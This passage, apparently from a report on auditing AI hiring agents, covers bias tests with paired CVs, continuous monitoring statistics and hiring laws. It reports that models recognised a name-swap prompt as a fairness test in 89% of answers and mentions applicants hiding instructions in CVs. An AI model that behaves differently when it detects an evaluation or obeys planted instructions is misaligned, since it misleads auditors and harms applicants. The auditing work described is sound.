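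To judge whether these shares are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated the share of people who would be rejected everywhere if decisions for each position were independent. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418^4). The researchers used each position's actual rate, and the observed share of people rejected everywhere was higher than the calculated share for every number of applications. This is partly because Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one company.

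The researchers then asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models. But under realistic assumptions about where people apply, someone would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

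For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if the employers decided independently. This supports the idea that a shared vendor makes the difference, but the support is weaker than it seems because the economists designed their applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one would collect rejections from unconnected employers too. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about individuals.

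Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that a shared algorithm excludes more people than separate ones would. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job however the employers choose. A candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because once the first has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the same list for the next. In their example, two employers hire in turn from three candidates. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether the employers share a ranking (two of six possible cases) or use separate ones (12 of 36).

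They also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes the exclusion of a whole racial or gender group more likely. Having several algorithms is safer if any of them might be severely biased, but if none is, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, while several separate ones still could by accident. They give more weight to the objection that several independent algorithms together contain more information about which candidates are good, although combining them into one could capture the same benefit.

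Hedden and Raghavan's argument is sound for the number of people who end up with jobs, but pymetrics only screened applicants. It applied a fixed cut-off, and nobody's score rose when a stronger candidate found work elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is worth little without a job at the end. That seems right for a single vacancy but is less convincing over a year of job-hunting, because part of their case is that any decent algorithm will change its ranking as people gain experience and qualifications. A score based on stored game results can't change until the person plays again.

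An employer can't measure this from its own records because it sees only its own rejections. The vendor can, and so could a regulator with access to the vendor's data.

### Paired CVs

Unlike outcome data, a paired test can show why a group did worse, because the tester writes both CVs and knows that they differ only in one detail, such as the name. Economists have tested human employers this way for decades.

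A screener that shortlists everyone would pass a test for bias, so it makes sense to check that the software responds to qualifications before changing the names on applications. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that some which looked unbiased were only matching keywords.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran both kinds of check on four openly available language models. They wrote a CV for each of 14 jobs in India, then made 14 variants of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three desirable ones, for a total of 210 CVs. Human experts agreed with the intended order of strength in about 80% of comparisons. Each model then judged every CV 20 times.

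The way the models were asked to judge CVs made a large difference. When a CV lacked three required qualifications, every model gave it a lower score out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive to the missing qualifications. Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weakened CV less often in only two jobs, and MiniMax-M3 in five. When the models compared two CVs, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two preferred the weaker one if the stronger came first.

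The study's overall finding was little or no name bias, but results differed between models. Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes made no significant difference overall. In a similar test with 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups in the US, three models showed no significant differences, while Nemotron showed 29. Nemotron gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An employer using Nemotron could not rely on the other three models' results to judge its bias.

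*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent test of how names affect models' hiring decisions. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to say whether to invite each person to a phone screen.

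Pairs need a different significance test, because a pair that gets the same answer twice carries no information about bias. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that split:

> χ² = (|x − y| − 1)² ÷ (x + y)

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, passed only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs (x) and only the Black-named candidate in 443 (y). McNemar's test statistic, (x − y)² / (x + y), is therefore about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The model passed white-named candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-named ones.

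Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, two favoured them by margins that were not significant after correction for multiple tests, and four showed no significant difference. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women and two favoured neither. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how developers train models to behave explain the reversal, but they didn't test this.

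A gap in percentage points can mislead when models have different overall selection rates. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so its 2.1-point gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku approved about 25% and favoured women by 5.8 points, so the ratio for men was about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

An average gap near zero can also hide many arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b showed no significant racial difference, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12%, favoring each group almost equally often. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but one applicant in each of those pairs still lost an interview for no reason related to the job.

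### How the test can distort the result

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used fewer CVs but a more careful design. They fixed their main test in advance and gave five current models the same applications under different names, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. Of 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, none was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval extending no more than half a point in either direction.

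This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger test. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models and used only 12 basic CVs, while Gao and colleagues reported each model separately over some 6,000 job adverts. Together, the studies suggest that an applicant's name usually has a small effect on recent models, that any effect tends to favour Black applicants and women, and that it varies enough between models that each employer has to test the model it uses.

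When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one application under four names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the models' answers identified it as a fairness or bias test. The models also ranked the four candidates equal every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. The ties do make this obvious version of the test uninformative. When the researchers mixed the names among CVs of different quality, only 2% of the answers identified a test. An employer would do better to place its paired CVs among ordinary applications, some distance apart.

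A candidate's position in the list mattered about as much as any name. The first candidate gained 0.11 places on average, whereas the models that Roy and colleagues tested tended to favour the last one. Scoring applicants one at a time avoids the problem, and shuffling the order at least stops it from always helping the same people. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error in one of their side tests. Black names had appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but those names were on weaker applications, and the difference almost vanished once they corrected this.

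The result can also depend on which of the software's outputs the tester examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models, some several years old, male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The jobs they recommended for men leaned only slightly more towards management, although GPT-4o-mini's top-five lists for the two versions overlapped only partly. An agent that favoured women when shortlisting could still suggest lower pay for them.

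That salary gap isn't purely an effect of gender, however. The male versions also described the person in words such as "decisive" and the female ones in words such as "empathetic", and a test that changes several things at once can't show which of them affected the model's estimate. When Keita and colleagues used the same wording in both versions of 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert.

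The choice of names raises a similar problem, since a name can suggest social class as well as race. Using many names at least keeps a few unusual ones from skewing the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, while *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 40 first names for each.

### Testing the agent as well as the model

All these tests examined a language model's answer to a single request. AgentFairBench prompts models to deliberate or ask for more information before deciding, but even this happens within one request, without a real sequence of steps. In four of its hiring tests, names associated with white men scored slightly lower than others, but this result is not enough to infer what would happen over three stages.

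A bias result for a model may not hold for an agent built on it. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of using the same model to screen CVs. In one, the model judged each CV in a single step. In the other, an agent for the employer and an agent for the candidate exchanged messages before a decision. The researchers adjusted the single-step cut-off so that both methods passed similar numbers of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, the single-step method then consistently passed 43 applications and the two-agent method consistently passed 36, but only 24 applications were in both sets. The study didn't compare demographic groups, but a procedure that changes which applications pass this much could also change the differences between groups.

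An employer should therefore send its paired CVs through the agent in the exact configuration it uses. The smaller the gap it wants to detect, the more pairs it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's, it would need about 1,000 pairs. It could make more than that by copying the 2,400 CVs from the invented vacancy and changing the names. For the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 points, like GPT-4o-mini's, it would need about 8,000 pairs. Applicants can also hide instructions to the software in their CVs, so the employer should test for that separately.

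Paired CVs test only the first stage of the invented vacancy. The employer would need scripted answers to test the chat, and recordings of different people giving the same answers to test the voice interview. The interview is the hardest stage to test this way because two speakers never differ only in accent or gender.

### What each method misses

Suppose the agent ignores names but drops every applicant with a gap in employment, then passes five in nine of the rest. If 10% of group A and 19% of group B have such gaps, 800 people from group A and 360 from group B pass CV scoring, exactly as in the invented vacancy. Swapping names on CVs would not reveal this difference, however many pairs the employer tested. Outcome data would show the difference but not the reason for it. To find the reason, the employer would have to suspect the gaps and test pairs of CVs with and without one. The employer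 would still have to judge whether the job justifies the rule, which can't be determined from counts.

Outcome data can also show no disparity when the agent discriminates. Suppose 55% of group B's applicants would pass on merit, against 50% of group A's, but the agent marks down group B's applicants because of their names, so only 50% of them pass. The impact ratio is 1.0 and z is zero. Only the paired test would show that the agent rejected 40 of group B's 800 applicants because of their names.

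## How is bias monitored while the agent keeps running?

A bias audit tests one version of an agent, with one set of criteria, on one set of applicants. The result may no longer apply when any of these changes, and in hiring all of them change often.

### What can change after a passed audit

A change in the applicants can change the impact ratio, even if the software stays the same. In the earlier example, the agent drops everyone with a gap in employment. When 19% of group B had such gaps, the impact ratio at CV scoring was 0.90. If the employer then advertises to parents returning to work and the share of group B with gaps rises to 40%, a third of group B passes and the ratio falls to 0.67.

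Recruiters can have a similar effect by moving a cut-off. In a hypothetical example, both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the cut-off passes 50% of group A and 45% of group B. A recruiter with too many candidates raises it until only 10% of group A passes. About 8% of group B then passes, so the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's drops from 0.90 to about 0.80, although nobody's score has changed.

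The vendor may also replace the underlying language model, and an audit of the old model is weak evidence about the new one, even if the same company made both. In the name-swapping test by Gao and colleagues, which included successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. Two Meta models released four months apart differed by almost three points.

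Updates that keep a model accurate can still make it less fair. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict complications after surgery, using data from 1.7 million operations on US veterans over 11 years. The researchers left one version of each model as it was in 2013 and recalibrated another whenever its predictions became less reliable for patients as a whole. Differences in performance by race and sex shifted over time in both versions, and updates during those shifts sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gap. The study did not cover language models or hiring, but there appears to be no hiring study of comparable length.

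### Agents that learn from past choices

Some agents keep a memory of earlier work and use it in new decisions. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026), for example, describes hiring assistants that use a recruiter's past activity to infer how that recruiter decides. If the recruiter has mostly picked men, the assistant may conclude that the recruiter prefers men.

In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) tested this with a simulated recruiting agent built on GPT-4.1 models. They invented 1,000 recruiters with records of past choices and had the agent rank 20 candidates for each job. To compare the rankings, they calculated each gender's share of attention, giving more weight to places near the top.

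In the most informative test, the agent received ten men and ten women and only had to rank them. Men's share of attention rose from 53% to 58% when the recruiter's history favoured men, and fell from 52% to 40% when it favoured women. In another test, about 60% of the search instructions the agent wrote from memory mentioned a gender preference. Removing explicit signs of gender from the histories and CVs nearly stopped the reordering from adding bias, although words such as "actress" remained.

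Those experiments didn't feed the agent's rankings back into its memory, so they don't show how fast a bias would grow from one vacancy to the next. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by following six models through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. In up to 30% of exchanges, the user placed an ordinary question inside a prejudiced story. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the model to score people who differed only in their group, and measured the gap between the groups' average scores.

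The results depended heavily on the model. With one memory system, the spread between groups grew by 5.65 points out of 100 for DeepSeek-V3.1 but only 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3. A standing instruction to ignore biased history helped only a little. A separate model that flagged biased memories before the agent used them cut DeepSeek's increase to 2.55 points, though a much smaller model in the same role did not help. Real recruiters may express fewer prejudices than this simulated user, but they use an agent for far more than 100 exchanges.

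### What to record and compare

Zhao and Wei warn that a score for the final output can conceal failures earlier in the process. The employer should therefore record each applicant's progress through every stage, including:

- the position, stage, date and result;
- the score, the cut-off and the agent's stated reason;
- the versions of the model, instructions and criteria, and any memory the agent used;
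- any correction by a person.

The result should have a separate code for applicants who abandon a stage. If the voice interviewer misunderstands applicants with some accents and they hang up, the agent never rejects them, so a count of rejections would not show the problem.

Recording the model version can be difficult. Gao and Jiang requested Claude Opus 4.7 by name for their screening experiments, and the service returned only that name, with no dated version. An employer in the same position couldn't tell from its logs whether the model had changed, so it would need the vendor to promise notice of every change.

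The employer should compare groups separately for each position, because Bommasani and colleagues found that an average across positions can hide adverse impact. The comparison should cover each stage and the hiring process as a whole, and it should include groups that combine characteristics, such as Black women. The employer should also combine results from successive rounds of hiring for the same job, because one round is often too small to support a conclusion.

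### Adding up evidence from several vacancies

For the invented vacancy as a whole, the impact ratio is 0.72, but z is only about 1.75, which is not significant. If a second vacancy produces the same figures, the combined ratio is still 0.72, but doubling the data multiplies z by the square root of two, to about 2.5, which is significant. An employer that tested each vacancy separately would find no significant result in either.

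Simply adding up the counts across vacancies is safe only if the vacancies are alike. Suppose a warehouse job attracts 1,600 people from group A and 800 from group B, and the agent passes half of each group. An office job attracts 800 from group A and 1,600 from group B, and the agent passes a tenth of each. Both jobs have an impact ratio of 1.0. But the combined pass rates are 37% for group A and 23% for group B, a ratio of 0.64, because more of group B applied for the job that was harder to get. The Mantel-Haenszel test avoids this problem if the employer applies it to vacancies instead of stages.

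### Why weekly testing produces false alarms

Suppose the employer now hires customer-service staff all year and receives 600 applications a week, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. It tests each week's results at the 5% level. Even if the agent is fair, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Retesting a running total every week instead lowers that chance to about one in three, because the totals overlap.

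A control chart, long used in factories to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment, reduces false alarms by setting a higher threshold for action. Each week, the employer plots the gap between the groups' pass rates and reacts only if it is more than three standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of a gap due to chance. A fair agent crosses those limits in about 0.27% of weeks, so the chance of a false alarm in a given year is only 13%.

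But with 600 applicants a week, three standard errors at CV scoring come to 13 percentage points. A chart with these limits would probably catch a faulty update that halved group B's pass rate within a week. If group B's pass rate stayed at 45% and group A's at 50%, however, the chart would take about 31 weeks on average to flag the gap, because it uses only one week's data at a time.

### A sequential test, step by step

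A sequential test accumulates evidence and accounts for repeated checks. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which an imaginary sceptic bets on the agent's decisions before seeing them. The bets gain nothing on average if the agent is fair, but the sceptic's money tends to grow if it is unfair, and the amount measures the evidence of unfairness.

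This is a simplified version with a fixed stake, which checks whether group B passes less often than group A:

1. Start with 1 unit of play money.
2. Pair each new applicant from group B with one from group A, in order of arrival and without looking at their results.
3. If only the group A applicant passes, multiply the money by 1.1. If only the group B applicant passes, multiply it by 0.9. If both get the same result, leave it alone.
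4. Raise an alert if the money reaches 20.

As a formula, with a and b equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

> new amount = old amount × [1 + 0.1 × (a − b)]

The limit is 20 because the error rate is 5%, and 1 ÷ 0.05 is 20. If both groups have the same chance of passing, the average amount of money stays at 1 however long the betting continues. The chance of the money ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. The employer can therefore check every day without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

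Group B supplies 200 pairs a week. With pass rates of 50% and 45%, the typical week has 55 pairs in which only the group A applicant passes CV scoring and 45 in which only the group B applicant does. The money then grows like this:

| End of week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play money | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 20.2 |

The alert comes after about six weeks, compared with 31 for the control chart. With real applicants, chance could easily shift the alert by several weeks.

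If the sceptic bet half the money on each pair instead of a tenth, the losses would outweigh the gains at these pass rates and the alert would probably never come. The full method of Chugg and colleagues adjusts the stake automatically, using only earlier results. They tested it on credit, census and insurance data, including cases where the model changed partway through.

A fixed stake also uses up the betting test's money during a long fair period, and almost none would be left after a year. If an update then cut group B's pass rate from 50% to 25%, the test would need more than six weeks to recover and reach 20. The employer can restart the test at 1 after each update, and should also keep the control chart for sudden faults. Each restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm, so restarting every quarter could raise the yearly risk to about 19%.

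Continuous checking can also make real effects harder to detect. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example in which an ordinary test of 100 observations detects a real effect 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the most popular sequential test. The paper proposes a way to avoid this loss, but it requires fixing the maximum number of observations in advance. That would suit a single vacancy with a closing date better than continuous hiring.

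### Small groups and small differences

Small groups make the choice between late alerts and false ones much harder. If group B made up only 30 of the 600 weekly applicants, the control chart's limits would widen to 28 percentage points, and the betting test would need about 40 weeks to collect enough pairs.

The employer could halve that wait by comparing each group B applicant with the average result of 19 group A applicants, instead of discarding most of group A's data. Lowering the alert limit from 20 to 5 would shorten the wait by a similar amount but allow a false-alarm risk of up to 20%, which may be acceptable if the alert only leads someone to examine the records. If the employer had ten groups or stages to watch, it would have to raise the limit to 200 to keep the overall false-alarm risk at 5%, and an alert for group B would take about 11 weeks instead of six.

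When a group has almost no applicants, no calculation can make up for the missing data. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the entry for Warden AI, a company that audits hiring software, acknowledges that the available data are sometimes insufficient for certain groups. For those groups, the employer has to rely more on paired CVs and reading individual files.

Large samples create the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap eventually becomes statistically significant. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) therefore tests whether the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance rather than zero. Its audits often ended without a verdict when the true gap was close to the tolerance. In the employer's case, a tolerance of three percentage points would lengthen the wait for an alert about the five-point gap from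 six weeks to about 37 weeks. The paper's audits also took longer when they compared only people who deserved a positive decision, because there were fewer of them.

### Who receives an alert, and what they can do

The employer should write down the responses before the first alert, when nobody yet knows which vacancy they will delay. One possible routine is:

| Check | When | Alert | First response |
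|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a fixed set of old applications | Before any change to the model or criteria | More decisions change than between two runs of the old version, or the gap between groups widens | Hold the change |
| Control chart for each stage | Weekly | Gap beyond three standard errors | Pause rejections at that stage |
| Betting test for each position | Daily | Money reaches 5 | Investigate |
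| Betting test for each position | Daily | Money reaches 20 | Pause rejections |
| Impact ratio for the whole process | End of each vacancy | Below 0.8 | Investigate and carry the counts forward |

A low ratio leads only to an investigation because the ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. In a vacancy the size of the invented example, group B's ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in ten, even if the agent were fair.

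Alerts should go to the person who watches group totals and to someone with authority to stop the agent, with a copy to compliance staff. The recruiter shouldn't be the only recipient, because a recruiter with a deadline to fill the post has a reason to dismiss an alert.

The investigator first checks the data, because a change in which candidates report their demographic group can look like a change in who passes. They then find the stage where the gap between groups appeared and look up what changed there.

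Rolling back means returning to the last version that worked properly. This helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the applicants changed. With a learning agent, the employer may also have to restore an older copy of its memory, or the old version will use the same biased history.

Repairing the agent doesn't help the people it has already rejected. In the invented vacancy, group B is about 27 passes short at CV scoring, but the employer can't tell from that number which 27 people should have passed. The employer can have the corrected agent rescore all 1,240 people rejected at that stage, from both groups, and ask a person to read every file whose result changes. If 60 results changed, reading those files would take three hours, compared with 62 hours for all 1,240. The employer can use the recorded versions to identify other vacancies that need the same treatment.

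### When the same application gets different results

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so individual results may change even when group totals stay steady. Gao and Jiang put 191 borderline applications through the same screening three times. In their two-agent method, the employer's agent questions the candidate's agent. With GPT-5.5, this method passed 28 of the applications (15%) in some runs and failed them in others. With Claude Opus 4.7, the same happened to 21 (11%).

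A single-step method gave mixed results for only two and five applications, mainly because it passed very few borderline applications. At the adjusted cut-off, it passed about as many as the two-agent method and gave mixed results for 15 and 14. The remaining differences between the methods were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that conversations between agents are less consistent.

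The chance of an inconsistent result is higher than 15% for applicants who might pass. Of the applications that GPT-5.5's two-agent screening passed at least once, 44% also failed at least once. The researchers later took applications that had passed all three times and screened them three more times. Of the 36 that both methods had consistently chosen, 34 again passed the two-agent screening all three times, compared with 11 of the 20 that only the two-agent method had consistently chosen.

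The study used made-up CVs that were deliberately borderline, so the rates would be lower in an ordinary pool. It also didn't compare demographic groups or include human reviewers, who may also be inconsistent.

Inconsistency is unfair even if it affects every group equally. Two applicants with the same qualifications can reasonably expect the same result, but the agent may give even the same application different results on different runs. The impact ratio doesn't detect this, because random reversals can cancel out within each group. The problem gets worse when hiring has several stages. If there are three independent stages and an applicant would pass each in 80% of runs, the applicant has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

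Random variation between runs can also affect groups differently. If a larger share of one group's applicants score near the cut-off, chance decides more of that group's results. If the employer accepts repeat applications, people who know to apply again gain an advantage. Someone with a 50% chance of passing on each run has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

An employer could run the agent three times on each borderline application and send those with mixed results to a human reviewer. If 300 of the 2,400 CVs were borderline and 15% of those gave mixed results, the reviewer would have to read 45 files, which would take a little over two hours. This wouldn't catch applications that the agent gets wrong every time, so rerunning the agent can't replace human review when an applicant appeals.

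### Who publishes results over time?

Researchers have built several tools for continuous monitoring. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias may change. They distinguish the fairness of the tosses so far from the bias of the coin. In hiring, the first is how many people from each group have passed, and the second is how likely the agent is to pass the next people from each group. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that estimate bias, with statistical error bounds, while a system runs.

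*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) expresses fairness rules in a language for checking live data. *FairMon* (2026) adds a graphical interface that plots the results over time, and demonstrates it on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending. None of these tools appears to have a published trial on a live hiring agent.

No employer appears to have published a series of results for an agent it runs, either, but some vendors publish repeated audits. The recruitment-software company inploi states in *Fair, transparent and audited* that Warden AI audits its application scoring monthly and posts the results on a public dashboard. Other vendors publish occasional reports. Upwage (2026), which also sells hiring software, audited itself for February to April 2026 and reported no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. The auditor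 BABL AI examined Eightfold's matching model for its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) and again for its *Summary of Bias Audit Results 2025* (2025). Those audits were 22 months apart, too long to show when a change happened.

Greenhouse has one of the more detailed bias monitoring programmes. According to its *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency*, every new version of its matching tool must pass a bias audit before release. Warden AI's *Greenhouse Talent Matching NYC LL 144 Audit Report* (2026) reports that the lowest impact ratio on 30 July was 0.84, for Asian men. Warden AI used 16,214 of its own test samples because it didn't have enough real candidate data.

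If the test collection stays the same each month, it is a good way to check whether a new version scores people differently. It can't show what happens when a customer's applicants or criteria change, and Warden AI cautions that the findings don't predict outcomes for any particular employer. Talent Matching can't advance or reject anyone automatically, so these audits don't cover a hiring agent's later decisions.

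Warden AI's *Endorsed AI Audit Report* (2025) uses 685,368 real records from a tool that scores CVs. It reports an impact ratio of 0.95 for women and grades the result "Clear". The gap is small, but with so many records, z is about 18, so chance can't explain it.

But the grading is lenient. Warden AI reserves "Concern" for ratios below 0.60, so the invented vacancy's 0.72 would count only as a "potential or minor" issue. It also treats any score above the median as a success, and a ratio at the median can look better than one at a stricter cut-off that an employer uses. The group sizes in the race table add up to 961,675, far more than the stated sample, and the report doesn't explain why. A buyer should ask the vendor for the monthly counts behind the ratios, separated by position, stage and software version.

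## What bias checks does the law require, and who is liable?

Few laws require an employer to test a hiring agent for bias. The best known is New York City's, which is one reason vendors publish yearly audits. Many more laws make the employer liable if the agent discriminates, whether or not anyone tested it. A US court is considering whether the vendor can be liable too.

### New York City's yearly audit

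New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, labels, ranks or makes recommendations about candidates, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to grant the request.

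The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor counts everyone above the median as a success, as Warden AI does. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, avoids the term "bias audit" because these audits measure only one kind of bias and only by race and gender.

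The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, a hypothetical employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. That figure is weak evidence because it covers only 12 women, but even if it were reliable, this law would let the employer keep using the tool as long as it published the number. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, and such a low ratio could lead to a lawsuit.

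### How a human decider can take a tool outside the law

Under the city's rules, software substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on the software's output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

In the invented vacancy, the agent rejects 1,240 people at CV scoring based on their scores alone, so the law would apply if the job were in New York. Suppose instead that a recruiter makes those decisions under a written policy that gives equal weight to the score, relevant experience and availability for shifts. The tool then falls outside the law because the score doesn't outweigh the other criteria, even though it still influences every decision.

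If the recruiter follows the score in practice, the employer shouldn't be able to rely on that policy. But the employer first judges whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how the recruiter decides. Experts cited by Law360 gave this freedom of interpretation as one reason the law is ineffective.

It also makes compliance hard to measure. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the rest may have broken the law, while others may have used no such tool or decided that theirs didn't count.

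### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

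These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so the exercise couldn't show how many employers had failed to publish a required one.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer instead.

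The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. An employer that publishes nothing when it should may therefore still go unnoticed.

The fines are modest too. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited agent for ten days would face at most $14,000. Failing to notify candidates could cost far more, because each missed notice is a separate violation.

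### The EU lets employers use sensitive data to test for bias

In the EU, data-protection law restricts employers' use of the data they need for bias testing. The GDPR gives special protection to categories of data that include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Comparing men with women is therefore easier than comparing ethnic groups.

The EU AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers, such as employers. They explained that an employer's own actions can also cause bias. For example, a vendor that tests its model in advance can't know what cut-off a customer will choose.

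Using the data must be strictly necessary, and the employer has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and strong security measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect it.
3. Only authorised people can see the data, and the employer controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
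5. The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The employer's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The first condition requires an employer to explain why paired CVs, which are synthetic, are not enough. The employer could answer that swapping names can't reveal a rule like the earlier one against employment gaps.

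The fourth condition is awkward if the vendor hosts the application form or an outside auditor does the testing. It is unclear whether a vendor that only stores the data on the employer's instructions counts as another party. The employer's safest option is probably to collect ethnicity separately, export the agent's decisions and match the two itself. It could then give an auditor group totals instead of individual records. Keeping the totals would also let it combine evidence from several vacancies after deleting the individual answers, if the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified.

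Article 4a of the EU AI Act states that it doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias. From December 2027, providers of high-risk recruitment systems must examine their data for bias. Employers must monitor the systems from then on, but unlike New York's law, the Act doesn't require a yearly calculation of impact ratios.

### State laws that make testing useful

California, Illinois and Connecticut have taken another approach. They hold employers responsible for discriminatory results without requiring a particular test.

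California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment-discrimination rules, issued regulations that took effect in October 2025 and are separate from the state's privacy rules. They apply existing discrimination law to software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. In a discrimination case, evidence of bias testing is relevant, and so is the lack of it. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they showed and how the employer responded. Monitoring records could therefore weaken an employer's case if they show that it ignored an alert.

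An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer could therefore break the law without intending to discriminate. The law also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group.

Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 in May 2026. Mills reports that, since 1 October, an employer's use of automated decision technology has not been a defence to a discrimination claim under state law. The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing, but doesn't have to. From October 2027, employers will also have to tell applicants what the tool is for, what data it uses and how it assesses them.

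Connecticut's provision, which Mills calls the strictest of its kind in the US, probably changes less than that description suggests. Federal courts already hold that an employer can't escape liability by handing hiring to someone else, and blaming the software would be a weak defense for the same reason. The provision's main value may be that applicants no longer have to argue the point. It doesn't make every difference between groups unlawful, and an employer can still dispute the numbers or the cause of the difference.

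| Law | Must the employer test for bias? | What test results are for |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, each year, by sex and race | Publication |
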